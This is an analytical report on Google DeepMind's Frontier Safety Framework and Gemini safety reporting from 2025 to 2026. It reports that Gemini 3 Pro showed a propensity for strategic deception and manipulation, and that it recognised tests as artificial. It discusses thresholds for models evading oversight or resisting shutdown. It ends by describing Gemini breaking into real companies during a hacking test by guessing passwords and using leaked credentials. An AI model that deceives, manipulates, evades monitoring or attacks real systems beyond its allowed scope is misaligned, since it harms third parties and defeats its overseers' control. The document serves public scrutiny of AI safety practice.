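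Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached that threshold, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had also reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on a set of biology benchmarks and about the same on a virology test. It still got a lower risk rating because, under version 3.0 of the framework, Google estimated how much harm a model would add in the real world instead of looking mainly at its abilities.

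The new method may well be an improvement, since quiz scores are a poor guide to what someone can do in a laboratory. But Google did not publish a before-and-after comparison, so outsiders cannot check how much the method changed the threshold. Google kept its CBRN safeguards on, so the change matters less in practice.

The manipulation test used 610 paid participants. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and others read flashcards with common arguments. The chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when it was instructed only to help the user decide.

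On research engineering tasks, Gemini 3 Pro beat earlier Gemini models but scored well below the alert threshold. It passed three of 11 situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Outside testers found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but they thought severe harm was very unlikely because the model was not stealthy enough.

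That reasoning depends on the model having performed as well as it could in the tests. Google searched the transcripts for deliberate underperformance and found none, but in several of them Gemini 3 Pro indicated that its environment was artificial. In one, the model wrote that the task was "likely a test".

Google judged that no CCL had been reached, so the risk was acceptable under the framework. The launch decision was "reviewed and approved through Google's internal decision making processes", but Google did not name a person or committee. It also did not name the outside testers in the report. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that if the testers had been named, they could at least have confirmed Google's basic account at release. Google named several testing organisations in its general progress report three months later.

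### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the cyber threshold

An alert threshold works as a buffer. If a model is below it, Google assumes that no model it builds before the next scheduled tests will reach the CCL. Once a model crosses the threshold, Google can no longer assume this and has to look at each successor more closely.

Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in February 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model's cyber abilities had increased and that it too reached the alert threshold but not the CCL. Google also tested it with Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing for each answer. After accounting for the extra computing, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. Even with a large amount of computing, the results showed no sign of greater ability.

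The card gives no scores for the cyber tests, so readers can't tell how close Gemini 3.1 Pro came to the CCL or whether it completed any of the 13 full attacks that Gemini 3 Pro had failed to complete. Zvi complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the framework tests but published only a quick summary.

The model card reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning tasks on which 1 represents a human expert's reference solution. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 1.04. On one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut a program's running time from 300 seconds to 47, while the human solution took 94. Google still placed the model below the alert threshold for AI research.

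In the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind had argued that a model was unlikely to speed up AI research much while its scores on this benchmark stayed low. A score of 1.27 is hard to call low, so Google now needs other evidence that the model can't do a research team's work. The high score doesn't show that it can, because the benchmark's tasks are narrow.

### Where Google decides for itself

Much of the framework consists of Google's judgements about its own models. Google admits that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", which is reasonable in a young science. But some of the framework's wording gives Google more freedom than the science requires.

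The most important clause concerns marginal risk. When Google decides whether the residual risk of misuse is acceptable, it may consider what other companies' public models can do and how well protected they are. Google DeepMind reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if other models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable clause.

There is a good argument for this, since someone who can already get help with an attack from one model gains little from a second, and strict safeguards on the second would mostly inconvenience honest users. But the clause lets the least careful developer lower the standard for the rest. Each company can truthfully find that its own release adds little risk, while the number of poorly protected models keeps growing. Google would also have to judge how dangerous a rival's model is just when it most wants to release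 its own. And a model inside Google's products may reach many people who would never have looked for the rival's.

The clause also conflicts with how Google defines its thresholds. Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a CCL doesn't change as rivals improve. But Google does take rivals into account when it decides whether to accept the risk. It leaves them out when deciding on deployment safeguards for ML R&D, which is sensible because a model that undermines Google's own oversight is no safer when another company has a similar one.

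Google gives itself similar discretion over security. The levels in the table are recommendations, and Google may accept a lower level if its protection matches what other developers give similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

A footnote lets Google skip the full capability assessment for a "low-risk" external deployment, such as one to a few trusted testers, if the responsible body finds that the risk would be acceptable even for a model at a CCL or TCL. Early outside testing is useful, and a small group is easier to monitor than the public. But without the assessment, Google may not know that a model has reached a CCL and therefore needs a safety case. Google does not necessarily use the exemption for a limited release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes CCL and TCL assessments for a model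 that, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google initially withheld from the public.

Google does not require the misuse safeguards for internal use because it considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with employees who might misuse a model. Those measures may be enough for most staff, but an intruder who takes over an employee's account could use the running model without stealing the weights. Google designed Level 2+ partly to guard against insiders, so it is odd that it sees no need for further safeguards against insider misuse.

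In a note on the acceptance rules, Google writes that safeguards should be proportionate to a model's expected impact, "thus balancing safety with innovation". Any company has to weigh the drawbacks of a safeguard, which could, for example, make a medical tool useless. But Google doesn't say how much risk a given gain in innovation would justify. It bears most of the losses from a delay, while most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people.

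Google also argues that some measures help society only if the whole industry adopts them. It recommends level 4 security for a model that can automate AI research, but adds that this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole". The argument is strongest when several companies have equally capable models, because securing one company's weights achieves little if thieves can steal another's. It is much weaker when Google is ahead, because thieves couldn't get an equally capable model elsewhere. Google's rules already let it act on this argument by matching the weaker protection that other companies give to similar models.

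Finally, the framework leaves unclear who makes these judgements. The governance section is one short paragraph, in which Google describes its internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews. Elsewhere, Google assigns the decision to "the appropriate governance function". The GovAI researcher calls the section thin because Google does not explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. Google's 2026 progress report mentions a Launch Review forum that approves models, but the framework does not link any decision to it.

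The GovAI researcher also criticises the lack of outside accountability. Google says it may involve external experts "as needed", but doesn't specify when, in what role or with what information. Anthropic, by comparison, has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

### What changed between versions

Google published version 1.0 of the framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit. It covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024). Version 2.0 came out on 4 February 2025, the day Google removed its commitments on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) lists the framework's two main concerns as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves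 well under supervision while pursuing other aims.

In version 3.0, released in September 2025, Google added harmful manipulation and gave more attention to models that might resist being shut down or modified, as Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported. Autonomy was no longer a separate domain, and biosecurity was now part of CBRN. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had also sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest handling.

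Google issued version 3.1 without a press release, but it added a passage on TCLs to its September announcement. The GovAI researcher considers the new version a real improvement because TCLs make Google act before a danger becomes severe, and because Level 2+ replaces Level 2 for the misuse CCLs as concern about insider threats grows. The researcher also finds the five-step process easier to follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have written separate documents for legal compliance, and the researcher tentatively welcomes Google's decision not to do so.

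The text also differs in smaller ways from version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), with some changes stricter and others looser. Version 3.0 allowed a model to be accepted "if, for example," certain conditions held, which left room for other grounds for acceptance. Google has since deleted "for example", so the conditions now read as requirements.

Other edits give Google more freedom. Under version 3.0, a later version of a model needed a new risk assessment whenever it had meaningful new abilities or performed materially better. Now it needs one only if Google also believes that the change could undermine its earlier reasoning. Version 3.0 also promised an assessment for the first external deployment of a new model, without the current exemption for trusted testers. If a model sets off an alert but Google thinks it is still far from the CCL, Google may now respond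 by updating the alert threshold. There is a case for this, because an alert that goes off too early is not much use, but it also allows Google to resolve a warning by changing the threshold.

Google changed the framework's wording for ML R&D from "large scale" to "high-risk" internal deployment. The change adds small but dangerous deployments and lets Google leave out very large ones that it considers safe.

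The biggest change concerns misalignment, for which version 3.0 had two exploratory CCLs, Instrumental Reasoning levels 1 and 2. A model reached level 1 if it understood its situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out a significant loss of human control. Google has kept that definition almost word for word but moved it down to a TCL. This is stricter in one respect, because the old levels had no rules attached and the new one requires regular risk assessments and acceptable residual risk. The GovAI researcher calls this TCL arguably the most important to get right, but objects that its definition is vague and that Google does not specify which tests would show a model had reached it.

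Level 2 described a more dangerous model that might undermine human control even while people monitored its outputs, including its written reasoning. Monitoring a model's reasoning is one of the safeguards Google proposes for models at the new TCL, but version 3.1 has no threshold for the point at which such monitoring stops working. In the change log, Google wrote that it had "incorporated" the old misalignment domain into a combined one, but did not mention that level 2 was gone.

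## The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and for three weeks it published no safety document. It published the results for severe dangers, including a warning about hacking, nearly five weeks after the release. Critics accused Google of breaking promises it had made to the White House and the G7 governments and at the Seoul summit, which Google denied.

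The campaign group PauseAI compiled a chronology in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Its dates for the release and the first two safety documents match those in TIME.

| Date in 2025 | Event | What the public could read about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model as "Experimental" | Nothing |
| 2–3 April | Google promises a report and explains that the release is experimental | Nothing |
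| 16 April | Google publishes a model card and now calls the model a "Preview" | Five automated scores, no results for severe dangers |
| 28 April | Google expands the card to 17 pages | Results for severe dangers in four domains, and a mention of unnamed outside testers |
| 9 May | Google updates the card for a new version of the model | A partial retest of hacking ability |
| Late June | Google publishes a longer technical report | More material, but still no testers' names |
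| 29 August | British parliamentarians publish a letter of protest | Google names several testers to TIME |

Google explained in a footnote to the May edition of the card that April's "Preview" was just a relabelled version of March's "Experimental" release, not a different model.

### The first model card

When it first appeared, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was mostly about performance. It listed the model's scores on 12 benchmarks, most alongside scores for rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. For safety, Google gave five automated scores, each as a change from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model broke the rules on text 3.6 percentage points less often. The main safety limitations Google reported were that the model refused some harmless requests and could sound "preachy". Google said it had run its Frontier Safety Framework tests but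 gave no results, and it did not mention outside testers.

The April card gave little of the information on safety evaluations and limitations that the White House commitments of 2023 call for. It had nothing on bias. Google stated that the card's scores did not come from human evaluation or red teaming, so the promised results of adversarial testing were also missing. The exception for findings that would be irresponsible to publish can't explain why Google left out the framework results, because Google published them 12 days later.

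The card came closer to meeting the G7 code, which *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists among Google's commitments. The code calls for public reporting on a system's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Google covered all of these except inappropriate uses.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager". According to *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025), he suspected that Google had released the model before finishing its tests. He also thought it possible that Google had finished the tests but now held back results until a model reached all its users.

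Google told *Fortune* on 2 April that it tested the model internally before release. In the April card it wrote that its evaluations, including those under the framework, "were held prior to release". The 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* omits the words "prior to release". Google wrote in that edition that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL). It described testing at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in ability, which is not the same as testing every model before release.

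The edit may have an innocent explanation, since by May the card covered two versions of the model. But Google may also have released Gemini 2.5 Pro based partly on its predecessor's results and completed the framework tests afterwards. Google could settle the question by publishing the test dates.

### The results that came in late April

The expanded card finally gave results for weapons, hacking, AI research and deceptive alignment. Google found that the model had not reached any CCL. On a new set of hacking challenges, it solved 11 of 28 medium ones and four of 12 hard ones, which was enough to cross the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. (In its later report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google credited the Gemini 2.5 models with six of the hard ones.) Google thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months, so it planned more frequent tests and sped up its work on safeguards.

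Security teams and governments would have wanted to know this on the day of release, but they found out 34 days later, when the model was already in wide use.

Google reported faster on a newer version of the model, labelled 05-06, evidently for 6 May. It repeated some of the hacking tests and published the May edition of the report on 9 May. The new version did about as well on those tests as the old one.

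Other parts of the May edition look hurried. Google corrected the model's average score on RE-Bench, the set of machine learning tasks, to 0.73, where 1 represents a good human solution. But elsewhere in the document it still wrote that the model achieved roughly 10–30% of human expert performance, and it cited the model's "poor median performance" to argue that the model probably couldn't do much to speed up AI research. An average and a median can differ, but Google didn't reconcile the figures. If the higher one better reflects the model's ability, Google's argument is weaker.

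The ordinary safety scores also changed. In April Google reported that the March model broke the rules on images 4.2 percentage points less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. In May it put the difference at 0.8 points for the same model. Google said it had improved its tests, so the old and new figures were not comparable. That explanation is fair, but it also means readers could rely on little in the first card.

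### "Experimental", "preview" and "once per model family"

On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no safety report because it was an experimental release. According to TIME, Doshi said Google had already run safety tests. Doshi added that Google used experimental releases to put a model out in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and that it would publish a model card when the model went into production.

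This would be a good defence of a small trial, because early users find faults that laboratory testing misses, and a full report on a model that is about to change may soon be out of date. But days before Doshi spoke, Google had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, and announced that it wanted to get the model into more people's hands "asap".

None of the pledges exempts a public release because the company calls it experimental. The White House pledge covers only models that exceed the industry frontier, but Google had advertised Gemini 2.5 Pro as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which would have weakened any argument that the model fell outside that pledge.

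The wording gives Google a better defence on timing, because none of the three texts sets a deadline for the report. Even PauseAI accuses Google of breaking only the "spirit" of the Seoul commitment on assessing risks before deployment. On a strict reading, a report that arrives after five weeks still counts, but it is much less useful because by then Google has already decided to release the model and people have been using it.

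After the first card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It said it would publish a single, more detailed technical report for each model family, and that the one for Gemini 2.5 would come after the series became generally available. This policy is compatible with the White House pledge only if the cards for individual models contain the promised safety results. The 16 April card did not contain them, though the 28 April card came much closer to doing so.

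Bankston worried that under this policy Google would stop publishing results for specialised versions of a model, which can behave quite differently from the original. Google did publish a separate card for one variant, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. In the April card, Google had also promised additional reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", with one coming soon. The results of 28 April arguably delivered the first of these, but by 9 May Google had quietly removed the sentence promising regular reports.

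Google's delay was not unusual. OpenAI released its Deep Research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI also declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. At the end of August, xAI had still published nothing on Grok 4, which it had released in July. These cases make it harder to single Google out, but they also suggest that a reporting promise without a deadline does little to make a company publish promptly when it is rushing to release a model.

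### The parliamentarians' letter and the outside testers

At Seoul, Google had also promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders, including governments, took part in assessing its models' risks. A company that used no outside testers could keep this promise by saying so. In April 2025, Google would not tell *Fortune* whether it had given Gemini 2.5 Pro to the British or American government testing institutes. Google mentioned "third party external testers" in the expanded card but did not name them or publish their findings.

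That left a gap in the results on chemical weapons. Google's own staff gave the model multiple-choice questions on chemistry. They also asked it open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but not about chemical ones. Google noted that the outside testers had covered chemistry, but it reported only its internal results.

On 29 August 2025, sixty parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025). The signatories came from more than ten parties and included members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a campaigner for digital rights, were among those who signed. They alleged that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, had given no substantive detail about outside evaluations and had refused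 to tell journalists whether government agencies took part. They wrote that calling a publicly accessible model experimental did not absolve Google of its obligations.

They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to name who outside the company tested each model and when.

The letter's signatories were right about the outside evaluations, but their complaint that only a "minimal" model card had appeared a month after release was unfair. By then Google had published 17 pages with test results in four domains.

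Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". UK AISI is the British government's AI Security Institute. Google also told TIME that it had shared the model with outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

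However, Google acknowledged that it had given the model to the institute only after the release on 25 March. The institute's work could still have improved later versions, but it could not have influenced the decision to release this one. The Seoul text asks companies to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", so Google was probably free to wait until after the release, but the spokesperson's statement was more reassuring than the facts justified. Google did not say how much access any of the testers had, and it did not include their findings when it named them.

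The promise to explain outsiders' involvement is therefore the one Google most clearly failed to keep in the spring. The April card gave readers no sign that any outsider had tested the model. PauseAI calls the failure an explicit violation. Google could answer that the Seoul text asks firms to explain their general process, not to list the testers for each model, and that it sets no deadline here either.

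Google also told Nolan (2025), for *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that it stood by its testing and reporting processes, but it did not offer a timetable. That December, Google DeepMind (2025) widened its partnership with the institute from testing to broader safety research, promising joint publications and shared access to its models, data and ideas. The wider partnership should give the institute more to work with, but it does not commit Google to any schedule for reporting on new models.

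### Reports on later Gemini models

Google DeepMind now publishes full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in the model cards. The table covers the main releases except the Gemini 3.5 family, which was already running in Google's products by the company's 2026 developer conference, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Google DeepMind’s Tulsee Doshi says AI’s next phase depends on user trust* (2026).

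| Model | First release outside Google | Safety documents | Published on the day of release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Card on 16 April, fuller results on 28 April | No, 22 and 34 days late |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Card dated November 2025, framework report dated 2025 | Possibly |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Card dated February 2026 | Possibly |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026, to cybersecurity partners | Safety post on 13 October, report dated October | No, if the partners' access counts as release |
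| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, to selected cyber defenders; 10 November, generally | Date unclear | Unclear |

Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro were released in the same months as their model cards, so the cards may have been published on the day of release. But Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) and the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro give only a month, whereas the Gemini 2.5 Pro cards gave the exact day, and readers can no longer tell from the card alone whether it was late.

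*Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reported that Google first gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out Google's approach to the model's safety 13 days later. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, whereas in 2025 Google mentioned outside testers a few times in passing.

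Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in a similar way. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented the model as Google's strongest, and *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Google would collect feedback from the selected defenders and adjust its safeguards before a broad release. That release came 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). The unclear date in the table is not evidence that Google skipped a safety report.

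These staged releases fit Doshi's description of a limited trial far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro's release did. Google can reasonably finish the public report while only a few vetted organisations are testing a model, provided it publishes the report by the day everyone else gets access.

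## Moving Google's AI responsibility staff out of DeepMind

In September 2026 Google moved its AI responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team includes some of the people behind Google's safety tests. Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* first reported the move in late August, after seeing an internal email about it and staff discussions on a message board.

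The team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises the *Journal*'s report. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) also lists radiological risks.

The weapons tests matter most for Google's published promises, because Google needs them to judge whether a model has reached a Critical Capability Level. Six weeks before the news broke, Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in an interview for Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that "we would not be launching" if Google found a model reaching such a level without appropriate safeguards. That is firmer than the Frontier Safety Framework, which has no procedure for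 a halt. King added that no model had reached that point, citing the evaluations Google runs throughout development. Google can keep her promise only if those evaluations detect when a model reaches such a level.

Google did not move everyone who works on safety. According to Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, teams working on model behaviour, privacy and security were to stay in DeepMind, and the AI responsibility team would keep its access to DeepMind's computing power. Both details are less certain than the rest of the story because the article is an unsigned summary with no references. Keeping that access would matter because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of computing power.

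### What the staff feared

Some of the team thought the move would compromise the independence of their research and make them worse at detecting threats. They expected to see less of what Gemini's developers were doing, which would make it harder to work out which questions to study. They also worried about cybersecurity threats in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). Staff took their objections to managers, and some asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down.

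Google had a practical reason to refuse, because global affairs would have received a weaker team if the most worried researchers had stayed at DeepMind. But specialists who object to a move and can't opt out may leave the company, and DeepMind was already losing people. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, went to Anthropic.

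These fears come from people who know the work well, but the fears are predictions, and nobody has reported how many of the 90 shared them. People also tend to dislike being moved from a famous laboratory to a corporate department, whether or not their research suffers.

Google denied that the change would affect its safety programmes. It said that many teams across the company worked on AI safety and responsibility, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". Informing safety is a modest role, since a team can inform a release decision without having any power over it.

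### The change at the top of DeepMind

News of the move came three weeks after Google replaced DeepMind's leader. Sundar Pichai and Demis Hassabis told staff that Hassabis became chair of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet on 5 August, while continuing to run the drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, and Hassabis's title of chief executive went unfilled. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini's development, frontier research and the Gemini app.

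For *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) interviewed three DeepMind engineers who saw the move as a loss of independence. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in California, while Hassabis works in London. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

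About two weeks after that assurance appeared in print, the *Journal* reported that 90 DeepMind staff were moving to a corporate division. Strictly speaking, Google hadn't broken its word, since DeepMind kept its own leader and its remaining researchers. But the departing team did some research, and that work now belongs to a division with other priorities.

The new leadership arrangement is also an argument for moving the testers. Kavukcuoglu is responsible for building Gemini and getting it to users. In May Google promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, and by August it had missed three release deadlines. A tester who reports to someone under that pressure may find it hard to recommend another month's delay.

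It isn't clear that DeepMind's testers were in that position, though. Before the move, Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* described some internal checks at the laboratory. King and DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, led a Responsibility and Safety Council that evaluated research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, dealt with extreme risks from future systems. These councils probably gave King's staff a way to reach the head of the laboratory without going through Gemini's developers. The staff need a route at least as direct in global affairs, but Google's framework, which has only one thin paragraph on governance, doesn't provide one.

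### Google's reasons since 2022

Google has reorganised this kind of work several times, and has argued for both closeness and centralisation.

In 2022 Google expanded Responsible Innovation, the team that helped apply the AI Principles across its products. It then moved the team into a company-wide Office of Compliance and Integrity for "more centralized governance", according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022). The team was part of global affairs by January 2024, when Google broke it up, *Wired* reported at the time. Google had therefore already tried putting responsibility staff in that division and abandoned the arrangement within about two years.

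That April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He wrote that Google had recently moved other responsibility teams, which he did not name, to its central Trust and Safety group, where it was investing more in AI testing. Those teams probably included people from Responsible Innovation. He argued that the changes would make it clearer who was accountable and strengthen the "feedback loop between models, products, and users".

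The 2024 plan sensibly moved people who studied the models to where Google built them, and people who dealt with products to a central group. The 2026 move is hard to reconcile with that plan, because testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is among the safety work most closely tied to the model itself. If working alongside the model's developers improved that work in 2024, Google needs to explain what has changed.

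The move has several possible explanations. DeepMind already had responsibility staff before the researchers arrived in 2024, so those who left in 2026 may not be the same people. Google also puts Gemini into far more products now, and a single team may be better able to track a danger from the model into search, email or a browser. Pichai's reorganisation may also not have worked. Google gives none of these reasons in its public statement. It praises having the responsibility teams close to one another and doesn't mention their distance from the models.

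In February 2026, under the old arrangement, King and Laurie Richardson, who ran Trust and Safety, jointly introduced Google's annual progress report on responsible AI. This suggests that people in the two organisations could work together without sharing a division, although joint testing would require much closer cooperation.

One of the engineers who spoke to Nolan said that when something is underperforming, Google's usual solution is "a huge reorg". The engineer was talking about Gemini's delays and the change of leadership, weeks before the responsibility team's move became public. But if the comment applies to that move too, we can learn little from the official reasons about why Google chose global affairs.

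### Separate from the builders, or close to them?

The argument for separation is familiar from other industries. Banks keep risk managers apart from traders because someone whose bonus depends on a deal is a poor judge of its risks. An AI developer has the same conflict of interest when a launch is late and, as often happens, the test results are ambiguous.

The case for keeping testers close to developers is also strong, because outsiders can easily run bad tests. To find out what a model can do, testers need early versions, suitable tools, plenty of computing time and knowledge of the developers' recent changes. Independent testers can still miss a dangerous ability, and their distance from the developers may make that more likely.

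Access is especially important under Google's rules because an updated model gets a new full assessment only if Google thinks it has changed enough to need one. The developers will usually notice such a change first, and testers in another division may depend on them to report it. But the developers have an incentive to decide that an update is too small to mention.

In its 2024 responsibility update, Google cited a DeepMind paper from that year and stressed the difference between "development" and "assurance" evaluations, which apply at different points in a model's life. Development evaluations help the builders find and fix faults as they go, so they need people who work alongside the builders every day. Assurance evaluations check whether the result is safe enough, and they are more credible when they come from people who don't answer to the builders.

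A company could reasonably leave some testers in the laboratory and give the final check to a separate group with guaranteed access. The team that moved seems to do both kinds of work. At least the weapons tests serve both purposes, since Google uses them to prepare safeguards early and to clear a model for release. The new arrangement could work well if DeepMind's remaining safety teams take over the early tests and the 90 staff who moved concentrate on the final check, but Google hasn't publicly described such a split.

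Even then, global affairs is an odd place to put an independent check. The division is separate from the people who build Gemini, but it has an interest in the results because part of its job is to persuade governments that Google's products need no stricter rules. A finding that Gemini gives real help with a pathogen, or that heavy chatbot use harms some people, would make that job harder. The team may therefore face less pressure to release models on time and more pressure to avoid embarrassing publications. The studies of psychological effects look more exposed to this than the weapons tests, because the framework requires nothing comparable of them and outsiders would not notice if a study went unpublished.

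A better argument than Google's for moving the staff to global affairs is that a division that deals with regulators has to defend what the company tells them, and a false statement about safety can be far more damaging than a late product. Lobbyists who understand the test results may also give governments better information. This works only if the testers' findings shape the company's message, and in most companies the message will also have some influence on the findings.

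Testing and advocacy were not fully separate inside DeepMind either. The interview in which King promised not to launch an unsafe model was part of the publicity for a new "bioresilience" programme, which offers governments and biosecurity researchers wider access to Google's models and agents to help them detect outbreaks and design vaccines. Axios reports that Google classes this access as a "low-risk" restricted release under its framework, a category for which it can skip the full assessment. King was promoting the programme while running the department responsible for judging such risks. Owen Larter's job title at DeepMind also already included "global affairs". For anyone worried about mixing testing with advocacy, the move makes an existing problem worse.

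Other reporting lines would avoid more of the conflict. The testers could report to Alphabet's board, or to a senior officer whose only job is risk, with a written right to see every model before release. In July, Hassabis proposed a more ambitious answer, a standards body funded by the industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the American government. Its testers wouldn't depend on any one company for promotion, but they would still need the companies to give them access. Leaving safety staff in the laboratory also guarantees little by itself, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed.

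On balance, the move looks like a mistake, though possibly a small one. Google has made access harder for the testers without moving them anywhere clearly independent. How much harm this does depends on working arrangements that outsiders mostly can't see.

### Evidence that would settle it

Test dates would be the most useful evidence. If Google published when the team first received each model, when it finished testing and when managers approved the release, readers could see whether access had become slower. A team that starts testing a few days before launch can do little except confirm the decision to release. Dates for models released before September would give a baseline, and Google could publish all of these dates without revealing anything about weapons.

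Staffing would also help show the effects of the move, particularly the number of biologists, chemists and other specialists. Total headcount could mislead, because Google might merge other responsibility teams into the group and report growth while the people who can test models for weapons risks leave. If many of those people resigned within a year, the staff's fears would look justified.

Publications can show whether the team is free to report bad news. Before the move, Google published some unflattering results, such as the finding that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor. The worry about lobbyists will seem exaggerated if studies like that keep appearing in as much detail, but well founded if the research on chatbots' psychological effects stops or is replaced by reports on their benefits.

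The clearest sign of this team's strength would be Google delaying or restricting a model because the team objected, especially if Kavukcuoglu's staff had wanted to release it. That would also be real evidence that King's promise was kept. Naming an official in global affairs who has the power to block a launch would be weaker evidence, but Google could do it immediately.

There is little evidence so far of the move's effects. Google kept reporting on severe dangers after the team moved, publishing a long safety report on Gemini 4 Argon in October. But the model reached its first outside users within weeks of the reorganisation, so the team may have done much of the testing while it was still in DeepMind. Models that Google starts developing after September will be a fairer test.

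## Gemini's break-ins during tests and the restricted release of Gemini 4 Argon

In May 2026 Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies during a hacking test. Google confirmed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. Twelve days later Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model so far, and gave it only to selected security specialists. Google's Frontier Safety Framework barely covers accidents like the break-ins. The Argon launch looks more like a safety framework working as intended, but other explanations fit the facts about as well.

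### How Gemini got out of the test

Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers, ran the exercise as a "capture the flag" test, in which a model has to get into a computer system and retrieve a piece of information. The system was supposed to belong to a fictional company. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that this company had the same name as a real one and that Irregular had left internet access on by accident, so Gemini attacked real targets. In one run it guessed passwords until it got in. In the other two it used login details it found in public repositories.

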